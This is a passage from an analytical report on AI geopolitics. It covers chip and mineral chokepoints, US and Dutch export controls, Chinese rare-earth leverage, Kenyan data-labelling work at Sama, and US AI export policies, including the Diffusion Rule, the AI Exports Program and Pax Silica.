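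### Lost supply and higher prices

Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint in minerals threatens buyers more by cutting off their supply than by raising prices. Akimitsu reasons that if a mineral makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the mineral's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent.

Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and contains 50 cents' worth of gallium. If the price of gallium triples, the chip costs one dollar more, a rise of 0.02 per cent. If there is no gallium to buy, the manufacturer cannot make the chip. Something similar happened during the pandemic. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy programme, recalls executives telling him about billion-dollar cruise ships that could not be finished because $2,000 of chips were missing.

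The value of a trade is a poor guide to how much harm ending it would do. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that a little over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. Losing these supplies could be harmless or crippling, depending on which items they are.

But buyers also benefit when a material is a small part of their costs. A chipmaker that spends 50 cents on gallium can afford to pay $50, so it can outbid other users for the remaining stock, buy through middlemen or pay somebody to start production. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, and companies announced recovery projects in six countries. The threat to cut off supply is strongest in the months or years before new sources open. It lasts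 much longer for EUV machines, because buyers can't get them from another company at any price.

Finished chips are a large part of a data centre's cost, so their price matters as well. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, cites a US International Trade Commission working paper which found that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips, which include processors, by 59 per cent.

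### American law and Dutch machines

A company's monopoly gives its government power only if that government decides who may buy. The United States claims authority over sales of many foreign goods through two rules. The foreign direct product rule covers items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The *de minimis* rule covers foreign items that contain more than a set proportion of controlled American parts. A brief by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, quotes the analyst Gregory Allen's view that the December 2024 version could cover every chipmaking machine made anywhere in the world.

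TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but the US government largely decides which Chinese companies they may serve. The factories use American machines, so TSMC needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never passes through the United States. Enforcement has been patchy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a massive failure in 2024, in which chips from TSMC's factories ended up with Huawei, and blames TSMC for not doing basic checks. In November 2026 the US government issued another rule. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, it closes the remaining ways for Chinese companies to have AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

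The Netherlands has kept more control over export decisions. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China, a policy the United States lobbied hard for. In 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, it also began to require licences for the more advanced immersion machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and are an older type than EUV. The United States then applied its own rule to two less advanced immersion models. In 2024 the Dutch government brought the licensing of those models back under Dutch law, but mostly by adopting restrictions that the United States wanted.

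Dutch policy still allowed China to import many immersion lithography machines. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts the number at about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. These machines can make AI chips, though less efficiently than EUV machines. ICLE quotes Allen as saying that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was selling fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines.

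In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan discusses his think tank's projection that ending exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The think tank favours such controls, and projections a decade ahead in this industry deserve some suspicion, but even a tenfold gap would be large. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of immersion lithography machines, but it is unclear whether allied governments would cooperate.

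These countries have commercial reasons not to join American export controls. China bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion of chipmaking equipment sold worldwide in 2025, according to Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) argues that American controls push Chinese buyers towards suppliers in third countries, so a government that doesn't join them can win business for its own companies.

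In practice, a controlled machine reaches China only if both the Dutch and American governments allow it. The Netherlands can block a sale alone, but it cannot easily approve one against American wishes, because ASML depends on American components, including EUV light sources from its own plant in San Diego. In theory, the Netherlands could also withhold machines from American factories, but it has never tried, and as a small NATO member it would have a lot to lose. Its power consists mainly of the ability to delay American demands and bargain over their scope.

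South Korea is in a similar position with memory. Epoch AI calls high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. China's CXMT has begun making a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

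South Korea's memory chips give it less influence over China than they would if it alone decided who could buy them. American rules have covered the most advanced memory chips since December 2024, wherever companies make them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea a "technological swing state", one that gains influence by delaying its commitments to either great power. South Korea seems to have had little room to do this with memory chips.

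South Korea also depends on its customers. Chips make up about half of its exports. The Straits Times' *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall* reports a central bank scenario in which lower spending by American technology companies cuts South Korea's 2027 chip exports by $50–100 billion compared with earlier forecasts. In Hirschman's terms, the buyers may hold the influence here, even though the sellers have few competitors.

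### Chinese rare-earth controls

China's government controls the country's mineral exports, and the United States has no comparable legal hold over Chinese refineries. In April 2025 Beijing extended its export controls to seven rare earths, and shipments of the metals and of magnets to American buyers stopped. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales of AI chips to China before those shipments would restart. This is the clearest case here of a country using its control of an input to obtain AI chips that another government had withheld.

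In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over some goods made abroad. According to *Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment*, this was the first time a state had applied a foreign direct product rule to minerals. China suspended the October measures after the US and Chinese presidents agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, that month. Powell notes that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

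About a week later the United States tightened its chip controls anyway. Miller writes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the summit in Shenzhen the same month ended without an extension of the truce, which expires in January. China's threat to cut off minerals won a concession in 2025 but did not prevent new restrictions in 2026. American officials may have judged that Beijing would not carry out the threat, or that they could withstand a cutoff. If China reimposes its mineral controls in January, the result will test its leverage better than anything so far.

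Rare earths probably give China more lasting leverage than gallium does. Akimitsu finds no good substitute for the strongest rare-earth magnets. Ordinary ferrite magnets are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of old magnets. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that American chipmakers could still greatly reduce China's leverage with reserves and second suppliers, although full self-sufficiency is unrealistic. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition of countries can match China's scale. Setting up reserves and second suppliers would take years, as would building a coalition.

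China may be gaining another chokepoint. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that a surge in Chinese output of older types of chips, which most electronic devices need, could drive other producers out of business.

Few countries could copy what China did. China could withstand American retaliation because it has a huge home market, its own armed forces and its own AI developers. So the best evidence that controlling inputs gives a country power comes from a country that was already near the top of the hierarchy.

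### Exposure to a chip shock

Leverage also depends on how much each side would suffer if trade stopped. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade.

The tables show indirect purchases that are otherwise hard to see. If electronics are 10 per cent of the value of a car, and chips are 30 per cent of the value of those electronics, then chips are 3 per cent of the car's value, even if the carmaker never buys one directly. Adding up these links across an economy gives its total exposure to chips. China's exposure is probably higher because its factories build so much of the world's electronics.

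Bloomberg Economics estimates that in the first year of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, China would lose 11 per cent of its GDP, the United States 6.6 per cent and South Korea 23 per cent (Insurance Journal, 2026). China's loss would be about 1.7 times that of the United States, a smaller ratio than in the result above, but a war would do much more than interrupt chip supplies. For chip materials, by contrast, the University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that the United States generally depends more on its suppliers than China does. Each country is weaker at a different stage of the supply chain, so each can threaten the other.

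A country may also be more or less exposed in AI than in its economy as a whole, a difference that an average over all industries could easily hide. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire notes that American AI chips come largely from Taiwan, while export controls have forced China to make its own at home. Losing Taiwan's factories would cut off most of the new supply for American developers but leave China's much smaller production running.

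### Taiwan and South Korea as precedents

The United States' share of the world's chipmaking capacity has fallen from about 40 per cent in the 1990s to about 10 per cent, according to Kim. Harit and Budania (2026), in *The Global Microchip Conflict*, trace Taiwan's rise to the widening gap between the cost of designing a chip and the cost of fabricating one. As factories became more expensive, designers stopped building them and hired a specialist, TSMC, which had begun in 1987 with Taiwanese government money and technology from the Dutch company Philips. South Korea's government promoted electronics and other heavy industries in the 1970s, and research that Akimitsu cites found that these industries kept their gains for decades after the subsidies ended.

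Taiwan and South Korea gained income and skill, which refutes the claim that countries' ranks are fixed. But the United States still has a large say in whom they may supply, which fits Cardoso and Faletto's distinction between growth and control.

A newcomer would find the same route much harder today. One of the newest factories can cost more than $30 billion, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), and money is not the only obstacle. According to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by index.vn, government support for chips in 2014–2023 was $142 billion in China, $55 billion in South Korea and $16 billion in Taiwan. Taiwan kept its lead while spending the least of the three. China had the money, the engineers and a vast home market, but by Allen's account, export controls on tools held SMIC to the low tens of thousands of 7-nanometre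 wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. If China struggles to catch up even with these advantages, a poorer country has very little chance of making the most advanced chips.

Countries can more easily enter the cheaper steps of the chip supply chain. For example, a country with an alumina plant can recover gallium by adding equipment to it. The Carnegie Endowment advises countries without frontier AI to look for chokepoints of their own. But cheaper steps give a country less leverage, because other countries can enter them more easily too.

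Taiwan's position may also weaken. The Taipei Times (2025) reports an industry forecast that planned investments will give the United States almost 30 per cent of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, with Europe and Japan at about 12 per cent and China at 2 per cent. If those factories open on schedule, most of the share that Taiwan and South Korea lose will go to the United States, which already leads in chip design and owns most of the world's AI computing power.

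## Data work in Kenya and other low-wage countries

Workers in Kenya label data, rate the answers of models and filter out harmful content. Frontier developers can buy this labour in many other countries, but they cannot do without Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories. If AI has an international division of labour of the kind Fröbel, Heinrichs and Kreye described, it should be easiest to see in this work.

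### What data workers do

*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) divides data work into preparation, verification and impersonation. Preparation produces the examples that a model learns from. For example, more than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, the dataset used in the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Verification means checking how well a finished product works, such as whether a search engine's results answer the query. In impersonation, people do work that customers believe software is doing. Some French shops had cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, were watching the footage and raising the alarm.

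Developers also need people to rate chatbots' answers. A worker sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices, then uses its scores to adjust the chatbot. Workers also sort passages by the kind of harm they contain, and the developer uses these labels to train a filter for harmful content. Content moderators do similar work for social networks, deciding which posts to remove.

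Developers rarely employ these workers directly. They usually contract with an outsourcing company, which hires people for the project, or post tasks on an online marketplace where each worker is formally an independent business. Several companies can stand between the developer and the worker. Tubaro and colleagues met a French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American company. The work came through a Chinese platform, which had advertised it on a Japanese website, recruited through a Spanish subcontractor and left daily management to an Italian one.

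### OpenAI's contract with Sama

Sama, formerly Samasource, had its headquarters in San Francisco and most of its workers in Nairobi. It presented itself as an ethical company that lifted people out of poverty. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending it tens of thousands of snippets of text to label, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects harmful text. A TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), made the arrangement widely known in January 2023.

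According to the summary of the findings in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), the workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, so the workers received between 11 and 16 per cent of it.

Sama had to pay for managers, offices, equipment and benefits out of the other 84 to 89 per cent. Law firms also charge clients several times what they pay junior lawyers. Sama's rate of six to nine times the wage is high, but its profit cannot be calculated without its accounts.

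Sama's defence of its wages suggests that OpenAI, its client, may have gained more than Sama did. According to BigDATAwire, Sama said that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage, and that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. On those figures, OpenAI saved at least $17.50 an hour, while Sama had at most about $11 an hour left after paying wages. But Sama had a reason to choose a high American figure, and many Americans have labelled data online for much less than $30 an hour.

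Data labelling is a fairly good test of Timcke's claim about unequal exchange, because a correct label is worth the same to the developer wherever the labeller works. Lower productivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the pay gap. The ordinary explanation, that Kenyans accept less because their other options pay less, is still possible and fits the evidence on local wages well.

### Whether the jobs pay better and teach skills

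The best evidence in favour of these jobs is a randomised trial by Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. The researchers assigned 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training course to three groups. The first group, of 286, took the course, which ran for five hours a day over ten days. Another 548 took the course and could also apply for a job at Sama. The remaining 281 got neither.

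About two and a half years later, the group with access to jobs earned 37 per cent more on average than the comparison group, and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The gain in earnings was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. These averages cover the whole group, but only about half of its members ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* adds that the group had more savings and was more satisfied with life.

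The evidence on skills is more mixed. People who took only the course earned no more than the comparison group at the end, and after 16 months they seem to have earned less, perhaps because they were holding out for digital work. So the job raised earnings, and ten days of training had little value without it. Atkin and colleagues also found that former Sama workers still earned more than the comparison group. This suggests that their experience there was useful to other employers, but those who left were not a random sample and may have been the most able.

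Sama's own claims about its former workers are weaker evidence. In 2017 it said that their incomes had risen fourfold after four years. But a 2016 audit found that only 32 per cent of the former workers sampled for Sama's follow-up survey had answered it, according to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. People with good jobs may well have been more willing to reply.

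A wage can be well above local alternatives and still too low to support a family. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that grades employers, found that Sama paid more than the legal minimum. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. Sama said it had based this salary on a standard method for calculating a living wage, but it had left out the cost of feeding dependants.

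Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. No worker had a permanent contract, even after several years. Between contracts the company "benched" people, leaving them to wait without pay in the hope of another project. Some workers said fear of being benched kept them from complaining. Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, whom it found through unions, other organisations and a public call because Sama refused a company-wide survey. This sample probably overrepresents unhappy workers, but the lack of permanent contracts doesn't depend on their testimony.

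### Who works for whom

Data work takes other forms besides Kenyan workers serving an American client. Tubaro and colleagues compared data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela between 2018 and 2022, with smaller studies in Egypt, Spain and other Latin American countries. They collected 3,630 questionnaires from workers and interviewed several hundred workers, managers and clients. They also observed four companies in Antananarivo.

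| Workers in | Main clients | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| France | French companies | Work from home through a platform, often beside another job |
| Madagascar | Mainly French companies | Employment in small local firms, often on short contracts |
| Egypt | Companies in China and the Gulf | Employment in small local firms |
| Venezuela | Foreign companies, through international platforms | Work from home, paid by the task |

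Madagascar is a former French colony, and about a quarter of its people speak French. Its companies had been running call centres and similar services for foreign clients since the 1990s, under tax and trade rules that favoured foreign investors, so they could easily add data work. French clients had come to trust these companies, so they gave them longer projects and confidential material. The colonial connection therefore brought steadier jobs than open platforms did, though the local firms were often short of money and wages rose more slowly than prices.

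Language and colonial history explain much less about data work in Venezuela. The country had hardly any outsourcing industry, but when its currency collapsed, many educated people looked for work that paid in dollars. They earned between 50 cents and $1.50 for solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the poor quality to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. If they are right, poverty lowered the quality of Venezuelans' work, which gave the platform a reason to offer them less of it.

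Not all data work flows from former colonies to the West, since Egypt has clients in China and the Gulf. A shared language and old business ties seem to matter most when a client needs fluent speakers or a supplier it trusts, and cheap labour matters most when it needs neither. Kenya fits this pattern fairly well. Sama required its trainees to know English, a legacy of British rule in Kenya, but its main clients were American.

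Tubaro and colleagues conclude that workers lose out in every arrangement because they are outside the companies that collect the profits. The study's evidence for differences in contracts and pay is stronger than its evidence for this common cause. Its methods varied between countries, which rules out strict comparison, and the fieldwork ended in 2022, before chatbots changed the demand for data.

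### The end of Sama

Sama depended heavily on Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had first hired it in 2017. Vota recounts that when a moderator named Daniel Motaung led an attempt to form a union in 2019, Sama dismissed him, writing that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying colleagues. Motaung sued both companies in 2022. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and language work to focus on labelling images, and cut 3 per cent of its staff (htxt, 2023).

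A group of 185 former moderators then sued Sama and Meta for $1.6 billion, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting, according to News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The ruling means that a foreign company does not automatically avoid the authority of the workers' own courts by hiring through an outsourcing firm.

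TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, and that in April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. That was about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article based on the Guardian's reporting. Meta had suspended the work a month earlier, after news reports that Sama's staff were viewing private moments filmed by users of Meta's smart glasses.

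In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets, and it blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama had reasons to blame its opponents in court, and losing the Meta contract seven months earlier must have hurt it too.

Hirschman's account of influence fits this case closely, because Meta could replace Sama much more easily than Sama could replace Meta. Kenya gains no leverage from Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because a labelling office has little equipment that a client would have to leave behind. The government has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and related services, which gives it a reason to keep clients happy. By late 2025 parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations.

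Workers have organised in response. According to Fairwork, former workers have joined groups including the Data Labelers Association and a global alliance of content moderators' unions. Thirty-five workers also went to court to challenge the bill. Sama adopted a policy in favour of union rights but never recognised an independent body of workers. Unions also have limited power over a client that can move the work abroad, which may be why the lawsuits have achieved more. More than 100 former moderators were still suing Meta and Sama in late November 2026, according to The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

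### Automation and expert work

Developers now have several ways to use fewer low-paid workers. They can train a model on synthetic data (examples produced by another model) or have a model grade answers in place of a person. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Labelling companies are automating too. Sama (2025) announced software that it said had reduced annotation time by 40 per cent. With that reduction, the same staff could produce two-thirds more labels (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), so demand would have to grow by that much to keep them all busy.

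As models have improved, developers have also come to pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and mark the answers. Much of this work requires knowledge of American or European law and practice, which favours people in rich countries. Kenya has doctors and programmers too, but Sama's workers were mostly young people with a high school certificate, and a ten-day course would not qualify them for this work.

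Expert work is not secure either. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Scale AI, a large American supplier of training data, dismissed dozens of people in December 2026 from the team that serves frontier developers, citing clients' changing needs. But several customers had already left after Meta, their rival, bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, so the layoffs are weak evidence about total demand. It is unknown how much work poor countries have lost to automation, because companies seldom publish what they spend on labelling and official statistics rarely count data workers separately.

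### The precedent of India and the Philippines

Supporters of data work often compare it to business outsourcing in India and the Philippines, which began with simple tasks and now employs millions of people. But the industry developed differently in the two countries. Indian-owned companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services started with routine programming and went on to run whole computer systems for clients around the world. The Philippines gained many jobs that paid well by local standards, but call centres, many of them foreign-owned, remained a large part of its industry.

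Kenya so far looks more like the Philippines, on a much smaller scale. Some of Sama's workers moved to better-paid jobs, but they did so one at a time, while the company was hiring. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same month. There is less evidence that Kenyan companies are moving into higher-value work. Sama was an American company, so its closure leaves Kenya with experienced workers but no local firm that has learned to win foreign clients and design its own services.

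Kenya has kept some of the work, since other outsourcing companies still operate there and foreign technology companies are still expanding in Africa in search of cheaper labour. Madagascar's small firms may have a slightly better chance of moving up, because they deal directly with their French clients and some of their projects last for years. But most of their workers are recent graduates who hope to leave for a better job.

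## American rules on which countries may buy AI, 2025–2026

The US government claims the right to decide who may buy advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into one of three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later and began to promote American AI abroad instead. In November 2026 it brought back licences for several countries.

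### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* a week before President Biden left office. Until then, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this requirement to every country, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, but made exceptions that depended largely on the buyer's country.

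The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could import chips for use there without limit. The bureau based the bottom group on an existing list of about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It then added Macau.

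All other countries were in the middle group, including Switzerland, Israel, Kenya and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. A company in Warsaw therefore faced a limit on chip purchases that did not apply to a company in Berlin.

The bureau gave each country in the middle group, including Poland, an allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and Poland could have bought about 49,900 of them. Digital Policy Alert rounds the cap to 50,000 chips and notes that a country could double it by signing an agreement with the US government. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so Poland could have bought only about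 21,900 of those.

The cap did not depend on population, so India was allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. It also made no difference to most poor countries. At roughly $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion, not counting buildings and electricity, and few governments or companies in the middle group had plans on that scale. The cap would have mattered to perhaps a dozen countries with money and ambition, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

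Three exceptions allowed sales beyond the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards it, so most universities and hospitals were unaffected. A company from the middle group that was approved as a trusted data-centre operator could install up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The third exception set no fixed limit for operators based in the top group, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in that group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States.

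An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could have put up to 70,000 in Poland. That is more than Poland's whole allowance, and these chips would not have counted towards it. The easiest way for a country in the middle group to get a large data centre was therefore to let an American company own and run it. The percentages also made part of the hierarchy a legal requirement, because they set a minimum share of each operator's computing power that had to stay in the top group, however fast the total grew.

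The bureau also controlled the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Companies from top-group countries could store the controlled weights in any of those countries, but they needed a licence to move them elsewhere. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control had its own foreign direct product rule, so it could also cover models trained abroad. People in Poland or India could still have used a closed model over the internet, since the bureau restricted only where copies of the weights could be kept.

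An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. The 49,900 chips Poland could buy under the cap, all in one place and used only for training, would have reached the threshold for weights, 10²⁶ operations, in about 58 days. A country under the cap could therefore have trained one model at the frontier of early 2025, but would have found it much harder to keep up as training runs grew.

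The bureau wanted to stop China and other rivals from using computing power in third countries to design weapons or prepare cyberattacks. It also wanted the most advanced AI development to stay in the United States and its close allies. Other countries would still get the benefits of AI if their data centres met American security standards, and the larger allowances for approved operators gave them a reason to comply.

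Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that it would slow innovation and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. Two European commissioners complained that the rule treated part of the EU as a security risk, when the United States would gain from selling to all of it. Their complaint was hard to answer, because Poland and Portugal are members of NATO and the bureau had not publicly explained why it trusted them less than Spain.

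Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. No country reached a cap, so there is no evidence of how well the rule would have worked or how much harm it would have done.

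### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the new policy in July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. CyberScoop quotes two of the order's aims: to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, and to "secure our continued technological dominance".

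Each group, or consortium, has to offer a package with five layers:

1. chips, servers and other data-centre hardware
2. systems for collecting, labelling and managing data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for a particular use, such as education or health care

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these packages. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term for AI since September 2026.) Salesforce, an American software company, offers its own cloud system on infrastructure in the United States, with data management by Informatica. The applications are AI agents that can run on Salesforce's models or other companies' models.

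The Commerce Secretary must find that a package serves the national interest, and part of that test is how much of the package is American. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, officials presume a package passes this part if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware is of US origin. The rest can include South Korean memory and other foreign parts. Whether a package reaches 51 per cent depends heavily on how officials count chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. A consortium that falls short may still be able to argue its case, because the threshold only creates a presumption.

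Foreign companies can join a consortium unless they are located in China or owned or controlled by Chinese people or companies. Each proposal must name a target country or region and the foreign competitors there. It is more likely to succeed if demand is clear and American support could persuade buyers to choose American technology over Chinese. This favours countries that have money and a competing Chinese offer. A poor country that China has ignored is a less attractive target, although it may have more to gain.

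Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, and the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. These consortia have 19 lead companies because some companies lead several groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake, Salesforce and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

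American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies, which can choose among them, but none of the listed companies has won a contract just by being on the list. The consortia also get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal finance. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, started its own AI programme in May. Sellers must still get a licence for any chip that requires one, and the US government can still refuse.

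Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal that includes only the layers the customer wants. This may be more useful than the menu, because a government that already has its own data centre or language model has little reason to buy all five layers.

### Pax Silica

While the exports programme is meant to find customers, Pax Silica is meant to bring together countries that supply parts of the AI industry. This non-binding framework, led by the US State Department, covers minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. It aims to reduce reliance on vulnerable supply chains, mainly Chinese ones. According to ITIF (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 governments had signed by August 2026.

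Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica soon after its launch, and India followed in February 2026. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India's decision was not a complete surprise but came sooner than expected. When it joined, India also agreed with the United States to promote "pro-innovation" regulation, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The wording is vague, but it could make strict AI laws more awkward for India to adopt later. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, citing supply-chain security and new business for European companies.

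Pax Silica's membership differs a good deal from the top group of the AI Diffusion Rule. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June 2026. Ten had been in the rule's middle group: Argentina, Costa Rica, Greece, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Taiwan was not on the list, despite its chip factories, and had only guest status according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Biden administration had ranked countries mainly by how far it trusted them with chips, whereas Pax Silica seems to choose members more for what they can contribute, such as Kazakhstan's minerals or the Gulf states' money and energy.

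On the day the EU joined Pax Silica, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said the statement's point was that governments should not treat AI mainly as something to restrict.

In August the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories that any country that also joined China's rival framework for AI cooperation would lose its place in the American one. Reuters saw the draft, and its report appears in TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026). According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, the draft says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but never names China. Kazakhstan had already joined both frameworks. The State Department had not sent the letter when Al Manassa wrote about it, and it is unclear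 whether it ever did.

Expulsion from Pax Silica is a strong threat only to countries that benefit substantially from membership. Getting chips, finance or large orders for its minerals gives a country a reason to stay out of China's framework, but a country that has only signed a declaration loses very little by leaving. Kazakhstan may also have some leverage, because the United States wants alternatives to Chinese minerals and would lose a supplier by expelling it.

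On 15 November, the first ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that economic security is part of national security and that they should protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. They also resolved to set up working groups on five proposed subjects, including supply chains, regulation and security. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Neither the EU nor Kazakhstan signed. This may be the start of an inner circle, or it may only reflect who was invited, since the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat".

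### Access after the withdrawal

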